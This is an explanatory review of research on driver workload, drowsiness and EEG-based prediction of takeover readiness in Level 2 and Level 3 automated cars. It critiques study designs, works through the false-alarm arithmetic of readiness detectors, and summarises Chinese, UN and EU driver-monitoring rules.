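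The analysis also covers fewer people than the 1,482 participants reported in its abstract. The sample sizes in its tables add up to that total, but they count the 71 Utah drivers twice, once for EEG and once for heart and DRT data, and also count the 30 commuters twice. That leaves at most 1,381 different people. Another included study, with DRT results published in 2023, may have used the same drivers as the first Utah project, since both had 25 women and 46 men. If so, the analysis treats results from the same people as independent, which makes the pooled estimates look more precise than they are.

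### How the signs of alpha and ERPs affect the average

To pool results, researchers must decide whether an increase in each measure indicates more load or less. Vasta and Biondi treat higher theta and higher alpha as signs of more load, and larger ERPs as a sign of less. Lohani and colleagues and the rest of the Utah group treat higher alpha as a sign of less load.

The Utah researchers read the small fall in alpha in the 2020 report as more engagement at Level 2, but under Vasta and Biondi's rule it would count as lower load. The fall is only about 0.07 standard deviations, so reversing its sign would barely change the pooled average, but a study with a large change in alpha could raise or lower it depending on the rule.

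A similar problem arises with ERPs, the brain responses that were smaller at Level 2 on the Bosch test track and in Solís-Marcos and colleagues' simulator. Under the rule, smaller responses would count as higher load, although both teams offer other explanations. Drivers in the simulator also rated Level 2 as less mentally demanding, so their ratings would contradict the higher load inferred from their ERPs.

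If these two ERP results contribute effects of −0.36 and −0.54 to the 19 physiological effects, and all 19 have equal weight, reversing both signs would move the physiological average from −0.03 to about 0.07. Both values are well inside the confidence interval, so the conclusion wouldn't change. The physiological results also didn't vary significantly more than chance would predict (p = .125), so large effects in opposite directions are unlikely to be cancelling out. But the near-zero average can't show that load is equal if researchers disagree about which direction means more load.

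### Level 3 in traffic

Vasta and Biondi excluded studies that tested only Level 3, partly because their search, which ran to May 2024, found just one on-road comparison of Level 3 with manual driving. Figalová and colleagues cite two conflicting real-world results for Level 3. The possible on-road studies of Level 3 are Várhelyi and colleagues (2021) and Banks and Stanton (2016), but researchers disagree about whether Banks and Stanton tested Level 3.

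Banks and Stanton had 32 people drive a prototype that controlled its own steering and speed and could overtake when the driver told it to. Drivers rated their load higher with the automation than in manual driving, reporting more mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Some researchers have classified the prototype as Level 3, but Vasta and Biondi count it as Level 2. The level depends on whether the driver had to supervise, since a car that steers, brakes and overtakes could belong to either.

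If the drivers had to supervise, the study adds to the conflicting results for Level 2. If they didn't, it contradicts the test-track experiment, in which drivers rated Level 3 as clearly less demanding than manual driving. Either way, the drivers were using an unfamiliar prototype for the first time. Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Acclimatizing to automation*, note that each person had only nine minutes of automated driving, and that the median load was 42 out of 100. They suggest that the system, which had a head-up display and gave overtaking suggestions, may have been hard to use, or that people were still learning to use it.

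Their own study shows how much load ratings can depend on the car and the drivers. In March 2016, nine professional test drivers who had never used Tesla's automation followed another car along British motorways at Level 2. They rated their load at 19 on average. The study had no manual drive for comparison, so it can't show that automation reduced the load. But the gap between 19 and 42 is larger than the difference between manual driving and Level 3 on the test track, which was about 12 points on the same scale. Comparing a Level 3 rating from one road study with a Level 2 rating from another would therefore reveal little about how the levels differ.

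The Utah EEG results can't substitute for measurements at Level 3 either, because those drivers were told to monitor the road throughout, a duty that Level 3 removes.

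## How does the driver's state change over a long drive?

The drives on the Bosch test track lasted 17 minutes, and those in the Utah projects about 20. If supervising a car makes people sleepy only gradually, both experiments could have ended before the drivers became much sleepier.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sleepiness builds up faster at Level 2 than in manual driving, so that after two hours drivers rate themselves 1.2 points higher on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS). If the gap grows steadily from zero, it averages 0.6 points over the two hours but only 0.1 over the first 20 minutes. The number of drivers needed to detect an effect rises with the inverse square of its size, so a 20-minute experiment would need about 36 times as many drivers as a two-hour one.

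The Utah sessions lasted more than 20 minutes because each included four drives. But drivers switched modes during the session, which breaks the monotony, and tiredness from one mode can carry over into the other.

### Too little sleep or too little to do

*Guidelines for monitoring degraded driver performance* (Ahlström, De Winkel and colleagues, 2023) defines fatigue as a biological drive for rest and distinguishes two kinds. Sleep-related fatigue comes from lost sleep, long hours awake, or driving at times when the body clock favours sleep. Task-related fatigue comes from long periods of high or low workload and includes the passive fatigue of a monotonous drive.

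Only sleep cures sleep-related fatigue, while a driver worn down by monotony needs a more demanding or more varied task. The two are hard to distinguish by measurement because the same methods detect both. For example, a driver who yawns on an empty motorway at three in the afternoon may recover at the first roadworks, while one who yawns there at three in the morning, after 20 hours awake, probably won't recover for long. Their EEG recordings and KSS ratings could still look much the same.

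Researchers can separate the causes of fatigue by varying sleep and automation independently. *Driver drowsiness estimation using EEG signals with a dynamical encoder–decoder modeling framework* draws on tests in which 92 drivers drove for 30 minutes manually and 30 minutes with automation, both rested and tired. For the tired drives, they had either been awake for at least 16 hours or slept no more than four hours the night before. Automation should affect rested and tired drivers about equally if it causes fatigue through monotony alone, but should affect tired drivers more if it mainly removes the activity that keeps them awake. One comparison of this kind supports the second explanation. Drivers' eyes were closed for more of the time under automation, and the difference was larger when they were tired.

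### Two hours on a motorway, by day and by night

Christer Ahlström's team made the same comparison on a public motorway, in a study published in 2021. According to ANT Neuro, which supplied the EEG equipment, each participant drove for about two hours by day, when well rested, and again at night after being awake since early morning. They did this both manually and at Level 2. The cars had dual controls and a professional safety driver, and the researchers had the Swedish government's permission to test sleepy drivers on public roads.

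Ahlström and colleagues report that driving at night made people much sleepier on the KSS, and that Level 2 made them slightly sleepier than manual driving, especially at night. They found that Level 2 had little or no effect on fatigue by day. ANT Neuro summarises the results less carefully, writing that driving assistance increased signs of fatigue "particularly at night", so a reader could easily miss that it hardly affected rested drivers. The EEG was consistent with the ratings in one respect, as theta rose when drivers were close to sleep.

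On the night drives, drivers had been awake for longer than on the day drives, their body clocks favoured sleep, and it was dark. Because these three factors changed together, the study can't show how much each contributed to the large difference between day and night. The smaller difference between manual driving and Level 2 at night is easier to interpret, because all three factors applied in both modes.

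Repeatedly rating their sleepiness on the KSS may also have made the drivers more alert. The Swedish vehicle safety centre SAFER describes a project in which Ahlström's institute will test for this with EEG, eye movements and heart rate. If rating sleepiness rouses bored drivers most, it could have hidden part of Level 2's effect.

The daytime result suggests another reason why the Utah researchers found so little. Their drivers were rested, so even two-hour drives might not have shown much difference. The title of a 2021 paper expresses the same idea: *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness relative to manually controlled driving*. In its three simulator studies, a total of 59 people drove manually for about 48 minutes and, for the same time, supervised a self-driving car with their hands on the wheel. The researchers recorded EEG and looked for the slow rolling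 eye movements that precede sleep. In the third study, participants listened to music of their choice during both drives, as many drivers do.

### An hour in the dark

Scanlon and colleagues recorded EEG in a simulator during an hour of manual driving and an hour at Level 2. The drive was very dull, at a constant 80 km/h through a night scene with only 80 to 100 metres of road visible and no scenery. In manual driving, gusts of wind pushed the car sideways every 12 to 15 seconds, so participants had to keep steering. In both modes, they pressed a button whenever a parked car stuck out into the lane.

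With the full EEG cap, alpha power over the parietal cortex was 1.91 decibels, or about 55%, higher at Level 2. Averaged over the two modes, alpha power rose by 1.33 decibels, or 36%, from the first ten minutes to the last. About half of that rise had happened by the second ten minutes. Frontal theta power was 14% higher at Level 2 and rose by 29% over the hour.

Drivers closed their eyes more at Level 2, and closing the eyes itself raises alpha. A rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of the difference in alpha. In the last ten minutes, the published eye-closure values were 0.11 at Level 2 and 0.034 in manual driving. If these are the shares of time with closed eyes, and if closed eyes make alpha four times as high, as in the second Utah project, average alpha would be (0.89 + 4 × 0.11)/(0.966 + 4 × 0.034), or about 1.21, times as high at Level 2 as in manual driving, well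 below the observed 1.55.

Like the motorway study, Scanlon and colleagues found more signs of sleepiness at Level 2 and higher theta in sleepier drivers. But their participants were rested, and rested drivers in the motorway study showed little or no effect. The two studies' sleepiness ratings conflict less than their EEG results. On a seven-point scale, Scanlon and colleagues' participants rated their sleepiness 4.7 after the Level 2 drive and 4.3 after the manual one, a non-significant difference (p = .26). Either the EEG and eye measures picked up drowsiness that participants didn't notice, as Scanlon and colleagues suggest, or alpha was higher partly because participants had less to do.

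In the hour-long drives, alpha was higher at Level 2 throughout, and with the cap, the gap between the modes did not grow significantly in alpha, theta or beta. An experiment that stopped after 20 minutes would still have found the alpha gap, which suggests that short drives are not the whole problem. The Utah researchers found no such gap on real interstates, so the dark, empty simulation probably matters more here than the length of the drive. In the ten-channel grid, however, the theta gap did change over time and was largest in the last ten minutes, but only 21 people had usable data for that measure.

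### Which signs appear first?

Scanlon and colleagues conclude that both EEG systems showed changes earlier than other measures of fatigue did, which would be useful in a car that has to warn its driver. The table shows when each measure first differed significantly from its level in the first ten minutes.

| Measure | First significant change |
|---|---|
| Alpha and theta, EEG cap | 10–20 minutes |
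| Beta, EEG cap | 20–30 minutes |
| Alpha and beta, ten-channel grid | 20–30 minutes |
| Theta, ten-channel grid | 30–40 minutes |
| Eye closure, in either mode | 20–30 minutes |
| Lane position, manual driving only | 40–50 minutes |

Both EEG systems showed changes before drivers began to weave in their lane. But the grid, the system meant for everyday use, showed changes no earlier than the eye tracker, and its theta measure showed them later. The comparison also favours EEG, because the EEG tests combined data from both drives, while the eye-closure tests treated each drive separately and so had less data to detect a change. An EEG measure could therefore reach significance earlier than eye closure even if it didn't change earlier.

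### Does attention fade faster at Level 2?

Drowsy brain activity matters for safety mainly if the driver also misses hazards. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee and colleagues, 2018) used a simulator to test whether people who monitor an automated car become worse at spotting hazards over time, and its full title describes such failures as "a Matter of Time". Scanlon and colleagues describe a later 40-minute comparison by the same team, in which drivers detected fewer hazards as time passed, both with and without automation. They also became worse at telling hazards from harmless cars and raised more false alarms, but only with automation.

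Scanlon and colleagues used a similar task but found much less change. Participants responded correctly about 99% of the time in both modes. They reacted slightly faster at Level 2 for the first 20 minutes and then lost that advantage, but the modes did not differ significantly in any ten-minute period. The task was probably too easy, since each parked car stayed in view for 3.5 seconds, long enough that even a quite drowsy driver could still notice it. In one of Greenlee's experiments, each car appeared for a fifth of a second.

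An on-road experiment published in 2023 found similar evidence. People drove a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan, both manually and at Level 2, while responding to a detection task. Across eight successive periods, performance declined more at Level 2 than in manual driving. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, and the researchers attribute the differences between cars to the design of their displays and controls. Attention may therefore decline faster in some cars than in others.

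If these were the drivers from the first Utah project, the small average difference in response time found there may reflect a gap that started even smaller and grew during the drive. The trend also suggests fading attention rather than a heavier load, which should slow responses from the start. It doesn't show whether boredom or the effort of watching causes attention to fade, because both would get worse with time.

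### Tired commuters on video

The evidence closest to everyday driving comes from Cooper and colleagues, who filmed 30 commuters for six to eight weeks. Video coders looked for yawning, heavy eyelids and nodding heads. On the first viewing, they covered the automation display with painter's tape so that they wouldn't know which mode the car was in. They recorded the mode on a second viewing.

Drivers showed more signs of fatigue at Level 2 than when they chose to drive manually (p = .016), but not significantly more than on days when the researchers had told them to leave the automation off (p = .353). The second comparison is fairer because the traffic and weather that lead drivers to choose manual control also keep them awake. However, judging by the test statistics, fatigue on the days without automation was about halfway between the other two conditions, so Level 2 may still increase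 fatigue slightly.

If anything, drivers fidgeted more on days without automation than at Level 2 (p = .060), which does not support the idea that automation makes people restless. Fidgeting increased over the weeks, but visible fatigue did not.

Cooper and colleagues studied drivers for weeks, but the drives were short. They coded 297 hours from roughly 650 daytime commutes, or about 27 minutes of interstate driving each, and compared weeks rather than the start and end of a trip. Their results agree with those from the motorway study's daytime drives but provide little evidence about the second hour of a journey or about driving at night. Drivers listened to the radio more at Level 2 than in either kind of manual driving, which may have helped keep them alert.

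### Long drives at Level 3

Nobody seems to have published an EEG comparison of manual driving and Level 3 over hours on a public road. In the nearest road experiment, on Germany's A9 motorway, 31 people rode in the left seat of a right-hand-drive car, where a German driver would normally sit, while someone else drove from the right seat. Two investigators judged how drowsy each participant became, but the experiment was mainly a test of the method.

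The closest EEG evidence comes from a simulated drive in which people spent 50 minutes under automation with nothing else to do. They reported more fatigue afterwards than after manual driving or while doing the N-back memory task. Four in five showed signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. The length of the drive may explain some of this, since 50 minutes is tiring in any mode.

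In that experiment, beta's share of the EEG fell with fatigue, whereas Scanlon and colleagues found that beta power rose over the hour. The two results can both be right, because beta power measured with the cap rose by only about 16%, less than theta or alpha, so its share of the three bands' combined power must have fallen. Anyone designing a monitoring system that treats falling beta as a sign of fatigue would need to specify whether that means beta's power or its share.

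Level 3 drivers are allowed to do other tasks, which is a sensible remedy for monotony. Cooper and colleagues list Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2019, *Asleep at the automated wheel*) among the researchers who have suggested countering fatigue under automation with other tasks. Mishler and Chen (2023) tested the idea for Level 2 in *Boring but demanding*. They had 117 people watch a 45-minute driving video and identify dangerous vehicles. One group also did an occasional driving-related task, another did an occasional unrelated task, and a third did neither.

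Everyone's performance declined over time, but it declined less in the group with the unrelated task. If boredom were the only problem, either task should have helped by giving people more to do. If watching only used up their attention, an additional task should have made their performance worse. Mishler and Chen conclude that both processes contribute, and that an occasional break from watching may help. At Level 2, such breaks conflict with the driver's duty to keep watching the road, but at Level 3 they do not.

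Other tasks are less likely to help a sleep-deprived driver stay alert. The Level 3 drivers in Wörle and Metz's simulator study spent less time on other activities when they were tired. Drivers may therefore give up the activity that keeps them alert just as they begin to need it. This also makes it misleading to simply compare drivers who are doing a task with those who aren't, since the first group may be more alert only because sleepy drivers have already stopped their tasks. To test whether tasks keep drivers alert, researchers would have to assign them to both rested and sleep-deprived drivers.

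Ahlström and colleagues accept that a Level 3 driver may rest but not sleep. Resting can relieve task-related fatigue, but waking up and getting back into the driving takes longer than the few seconds a takeover request may allow. A tired driver who leans back and closes their eyes on a motorway at night may find it difficult to rest without falling asleep.

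## Can EEG show whether a driver is ready to take over?

If a Level 3 car could detect that its driver had dozed off, it could wake them well before they had to take over. EEG looks promising for this because it differs between alert and sleepy drivers. But to make the car safer, EEG would have to predict how well a driver will take over, and a difference between two states doesn't show that it can. For example, a detector might recognise every driver who is playing a game on a tablet and still be useless if those drivers brake as promptly as everyone else.

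Readiness also depends on how much time the driver has. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. A driver who needs five seconds to take over is ready for a lane closure ten seconds ahead but not for one three seconds ahead, even if their brain activity is the same in both cases.

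### EEG detected distraction but not slow reactions

Van Miltenburg, Lemmers and colleagues (2022) tested both claims in a simulator experiment with 23 drivers, reported in *Can EEG Measurements be Used to Estimate the Performance of Taking over*. Participants rode through a city at Level 3 while playing an easy version of the computer game Snake, a harder version, or no game. Each condition included at least six takeover requests. Sometimes a stalled car blocked the lane and the driver had to brake, and sometimes the car was in the other lane and the driver could ignore it. The researchers allowed about three seconds for the whole event, half for taking over and half for braking to a stop from 50 km/h.

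Drivers took 1.18 seconds to brake when they were not playing a game, 1.34 with the easy version and 1.41 with the harder one. The difference between the harder game and no game was significant. At 50 km/h, that difference adds about three metres to the stopping distance.

In the EEG, alpha and beta power also differed between playing and not playing, and theta power differed between the harder game and no game. These differences were clearest when the researchers used the 50 seconds of EEG before each event. But none of the three bands predicted reaction time at any of the six lengths of EEG they tested, from 10 to 110 seconds.

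Both findings can be true. The game accounted for about 5% of the variation in reaction time and about 8% of the variation in alpha. If the game were the only thing linking the two, alpha would account for at most 0.05 × 0.08, or 0.4%, of the variation in reaction time. Judging by the published statistics, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a link only if it accounted for about 3% or more. The result makes a strong link unlikely. A weak one is still possible, but it would be of little use to a car.

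The evidence that EEG detected distraction is weakened by the fact that all participants went through the conditions in the same order. Alpha could have risen over the hour because they were getting bored. Van Miltenburg and colleagues consider this unlikely because they read the rise in theta as a sign that participants were becoming more mentally challenged as the session went on. But theta also rises with drowsiness, so it can't rule out boredom. They also found no trend across the events within each condition, which is stronger evidence against boredom.

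### A model with 84% accuracy

Huang and Zhang (2024), in *EEG-Based Prediction of Driver Takeover Performance*, reached the opposite conclusion. They analysed data from 69 drivers aged 18 to 28, who typed Chinese characters on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h. Eight times, the car signalled them to take over about ten seconds before reaching a hazard, such as a landslide or a broken-down vehicle. Three trained raters scored videos of the takeovers, and the researchers sorted the scores into good, medium and poor.

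Several algorithms then predicted the category from the 20 seconds of EEG before the request. The best one was right 84.2% of the time, compared with about 40% for always guessing the most common category. It did worst on poor takeovers, which matter most for safety, and classified only 68.9% of them correctly.

The true accuracy for a new driver may be much lower. Huang and Zhang cut the EEG into three-second windows that started one second apart, so neighbouring windows shared two-thirds of their data. They repeatedly trained the algorithms on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest, but don't say whether they kept each driver's windows together. If they split the windows at random, the test data contained near-copies of the training data.

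An algorithm could also learn to identify individual drivers from their EEG, since people with high alpha on one drive tend to have it on others. If a driver handled several hazards badly, the algorithm could then predict another bad takeover without detecting the driver's state at that moment. Huang and Zhang standardised the data to reduce individual differences, which makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

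It is also unclear whether the useful signal came from the brain. Of the 15 most informative measures, 12 were in the beta band (13–30 Hz), and the top two came from an electrode on the right side of the head, near a jaw muscle. Huang and Zhang suggest that this signal reflects the speed of mental processing, but muscles also produce signals in the upper part of the band. Jaw tension might still help predict a bad takeover, but a cheaper sensor could measure it.

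### Tasks, traffic and the hazard itself

Researchers have also used EEG to compare different kinds of takeover request. In a 2020 simulator experiment, an alert that combined light, sound and vibration scored highest on several EEG indexes. These indexes show how drivers' brains responded to the alert, but the experiment didn't focus on how quickly drivers took over or how well they then drove.

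Guo and colleagues recorded drivers' EEG and measured how they took over. According to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site, drivers had lower theta and alpha activity during complex decision tasks and took longer to regain control. They regained control fastest when they had a simple perception task in dense traffic. Decision tasks also brought drivers closer to a collision, although their acceleration was steadier. The summary doesn't give the setting or the number of drivers.

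Guo and colleagues interpret lower theta as a sign of higher load, whereas most driving researchers associate high load with higher theta. Designers of a monitoring system would need to know which pattern to expect from a driver who is thinking hard. Guo and colleagues also found that reaction time predicted how safe and stable the takeover was, but a car can measure reaction time only after it has asked the driver to take over, which is too late for a warning.

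*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, July 2026), a simulator study of 38 drivers, found that the type of hazard mattered more than what the driver had been doing. The drivers had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory task until the car asked them to take over. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road or a crashed vehicle blocking a lane. The researchers measured pulse and skin conductance with a wristband, and blood oxygen in the front of the brain by shining near-infrared light through the forehead, but they didn't use EEG.

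Drivers with no other task took about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to deal with the crashed vehicle. The other tasks changed these times by less than a second. But the researchers timed from the driver's first movement of the wheel or pedals, so they left out the time the driver took to respond, which is probably what distraction affects most. They also recorded the car's movements only once a second. They could easily have missed a delay like the quarter of a second that van Miltenburg and colleagues found.

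The comparison between hazards also has problems. A pedestrian who stops in the road may take longer to get past than a stationary car, however alert the driver is. The pedestrian also always came earlier in the experiment, so drivers had more practice by the time they met the crash. Azimi and colleagues expected the body and brain measures to be related to takeover performance, but they report only how each varied with the task and the hazard. Their results therefore don't show that the hazard predicts takeover performance better than the driver's measured state does.

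Some of those measures also changed in an unexpected direction. Drivers rated the takeover as less mentally demanding after the memory task than after riding with nothing else to do. They also had fewer skin responses in total with the memory task, but not significantly fewer per minute. Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching and waiting for something to happen may be demanding in itself. If they are right, a driver with nothing to do isn't necessarily the best prepared to take over.

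### Sleepy drivers

Drowsiness may be a more promising target than distraction, because EEG changes so much as people fall asleep. In *Drowsiness Effect to Drivers Behavior in Automated Driving*, a 2021 experiment with eight people, Ito found that drowsy drivers had more alpha activity and tended to recognise a hazard later. A link between alpha and late hazard recognition is closer to what a Level 3 car needs, but eight people are too few to show how well alpha would work as a warning.

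In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), EEG confirmed that takeover requests woke all 24 participants from sleep at least once. Takeovers took 16.4 seconds on average, longer than the ten seconds that Huang and Zhang's drivers had before reaching a hazard. EEG was useful because it showed how deeply participants were sleeping. But signal noise prevented the researchers from identifying the last sleep stage in five recordings, and a camera could detect most sleeping drivers from their closed eyes.

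EEG can also reveal differences between groups that are of little use for judging a driver's readiness at a given moment. *Neurophysiological Characteristics Associated with Driving Abilities in Older Adults*, a 2026 review, describes a simulator study by Devos and colleagues in which older people with cognitive impairment had abnormal frontal theta during takeovers and reacted more slowly. Detecting this pattern might show that a driver is generally slow to take over, but not whether the driver is ready on a particular occasion.

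### Testing on new drivers and rare takeovers

A useful predictor must work on people it wasn't trained on, because a car's buyer won't have taken part in the experiment. In *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 15 people riding as passengers in a simulator and trained an algorithm to detect when they were facing a dangerous situation. Its accuracy was 85.0% when it was trained on data from the same person, but 64.9% on new people. Since guessing would give 50%, it lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

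Testing on new people requires a lot of data, and little is public. *ViE-Take* (2025) lists only three public data sets on takeovers. One includes EEG, recorded from 20 people in a simulator.

EEG must also improve on predictions from measures that are easier to collect. A 2025 simulator study, *Highly automated driving*, used tests of attention and other mental abilities, done outside the simulator, to predict whether people would take over successfully. Its predictions were right 70.8% of the time without EEG. Eye tracking can also be used for prediction. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, used eye movements in the five seconds before a simulated takeover to predict how quickly drivers would react. But they could analyse only 27 of their 42 participants, so eye tracking loses data too.

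Takeovers are also far too frequent in experiments. Huang and Zhang's drivers had eight within an hour, and van Miltenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers responded about a second faster after repeated takeovers. A participant who has just taken over will probably expect another request, while an owner might go weeks without one.

Realistic tests would need to be very large. Suppose researchers want to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share of unready drivers that a system detects. If the true share is 90%, they need about 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1/0.1², or 35, unready drivers. If 1 driver in 50 is unready, they would have to observe about 1,750 takeovers. They could save time by testing people who had missed a night's sleep, but these drivers might be much easier to detect than slightly drowsy ones after lunch.

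### How a 90% accurate detector gives mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector flags 90% of unready drivers and correctly clears 90% of ready ones. If 1 driver in 50 is unready, 1,000 drivers would produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unready drivers | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Ready drivers | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| **Total** | **116** | **884** | **1,000** |

Of the 116 alarms, 98 (84%) are false. A single accuracy figure is a poor measure of such a device, because one that always reported "ready" would be right for 98% of drivers but would never detect an unready one.

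If p is the share of drivers who are unready, the share of alarms that are correct is

(detection rate × p) / [detection rate × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)]

Here the share of alarms that are correct is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. In Huang and Zhang's experiment, 21% of takeovers were poor. If the same share of drivers were unready, 71% of this detector's alarms would be correct. A system that does well in an experiment can therefore give mostly false alarms on the road if unready drivers are rarer there.

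If 1 driver in 50 is unready, a detector that catches 90% of unready drivers would also have to correctly identify about 98.2% of ready drivers for half its alarms to be correct. The ability tests in *Highly automated driving* fell well short of this, identifying 60.4% of the people who failed to take over and 79.4% of those who succeeded. At those rates, in a group of 1,000 drivers, they would catch 12 of the 20 unready drivers and raise about 202 false alarms.

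A car would also check its driver repeatedly. With one check a minute and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a ready driver would get an average of six false alarms an hour. If errors were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would cut the false alarms among the 1,000 drivers from 98 to about 10, while still catching 16 of the 20 unready drivers. But errors probably aren't independent, because someone whose alpha is naturally high could set off the detector every time.

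The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the car responds to an alarm. A chime that prompts the driver to look up is a small annoyance, though drivers may learn to ignore it. Slowing to a stop on a motorway because of a false alarm could be dangerous.

### What cars must monitor

From 1 July 2027, the Chinese standard GB 44721-2026 will require Level 3 cars to monitor the driver's ability to take over. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems but not to automated parking, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on roads. 蔺 reports that they must also tell users what the system can't do and when the user's role changes, and that outside laboratories will run confirmation tests. A separate Chinese standard for driver assistance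 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

Many other countries follow *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, which have primary control of the vehicle while active. According to Plaut, a consultancy, the regulation now also covers lorries and buses, which must have a system that checks whether the driver is present and available to take back control. A driver can be available without being able to take over well, because someone who is awake and in the seat may still need several seconds to work out why the car has requested a takeover.

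Distraction warnings have been compulsory in all new vehicles in the European Union since 7 July 2026, according to *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning Systems Now Mandatory Across All New EU Vehicles* (Larkin, 2026). EU technical rules require these systems to monitor the driver's gaze within set areas, by day and by night. Larkin explains that carmakers typically need sensors that follow the head and eyes, because steering and lane position don't reliably show where a driver is looking. Much of the article comes from Smart Eye, which sells this technology, so the prediction that the rule will save lives is not independent evidence.

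Drowsiness warnings are also compulsory in the EU, but the rule, published on EUR-Lex, describes systems that judge the driver's condition indirectly, from driving or steering patterns. According to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, the first production system, from Volvo, used a forward-facing camera to track the car's position in its lane. Many later systems look for steering movements typical of fatigue, and some also consider journey time and time of day. These methods lose most of their value when the car steers itself.

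Newer systems monitor the driver with a camera. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, scores how these systems respond to different kinds of distraction. Drivers turn their heads away from the road in an "owl" movement and move mainly their eyes in a "lizard" movement. A system that tracks only the head could miss a driver who glances down at a phone without moving their head.

Monitoring gaze makes sense at Level 2, where drivers must watch the road, although they can look straight at something without taking it in. At Level 3, drivers are allowed to look away, for example to watch a film, so the car has to judge whether they could take over, which it can't do from gaze alone. In principle, EEG could help with both problems, but it hasn't yet been shown to predict takeovers reliably, and few drivers would put on a cap of electrodes before each trip.

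### A wristband in real Level 2 driving

A wristband is much easier to wear than EEG equipment. Fernandez-Matellan, Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals*, tested one on the road at Level 2. It recorded pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and wrist movement. Most of the data came from one driver, who completed 26 sessions totalling 13 to 19.5 hours.

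An algorithm sorted the recordings into four classes based on what was happening in the experiment, such as the driver relaxing in the parked car, driving manually, or using the automation while following instructions about where to look. The researchers tested the algorithm on whole sessions that it hadn't trained on, which avoids the problem of overlapping windows. It was right 60% of the time when it had trained only on the same driver, 54% when it had also trained on other people, and 50% when it had trained only on others. Guessing among four equally common classes would be right 25% of the time.

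The algorithm was best at recognising the low-demand baseline, with an accuracy of 88.4%. But its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 70%. These figures imply that the baseline made up roughly 14% to 25% of the data, so always answering "not baseline" would have been right 75% to 86% of the time. The algorithm may also have recognised some classes from the wristband's movement alone, since a driver's wrist moves differently in a parked car, in manual driving and at Level 2.

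The classes describe the driver's situation, not their readiness, and the study didn't test whether the wristband could predict how well the driver would take over. It showed that a driver can wear the sensor for many hours of real driving, which would be hard with an EEG cap. But the best results required many sessions from the same person, so a new owner might have to drive for weeks before the system worked properly. At Level 2, the system must also detect whether the driver is watching the road, which a camera can check more directly than a wristband.
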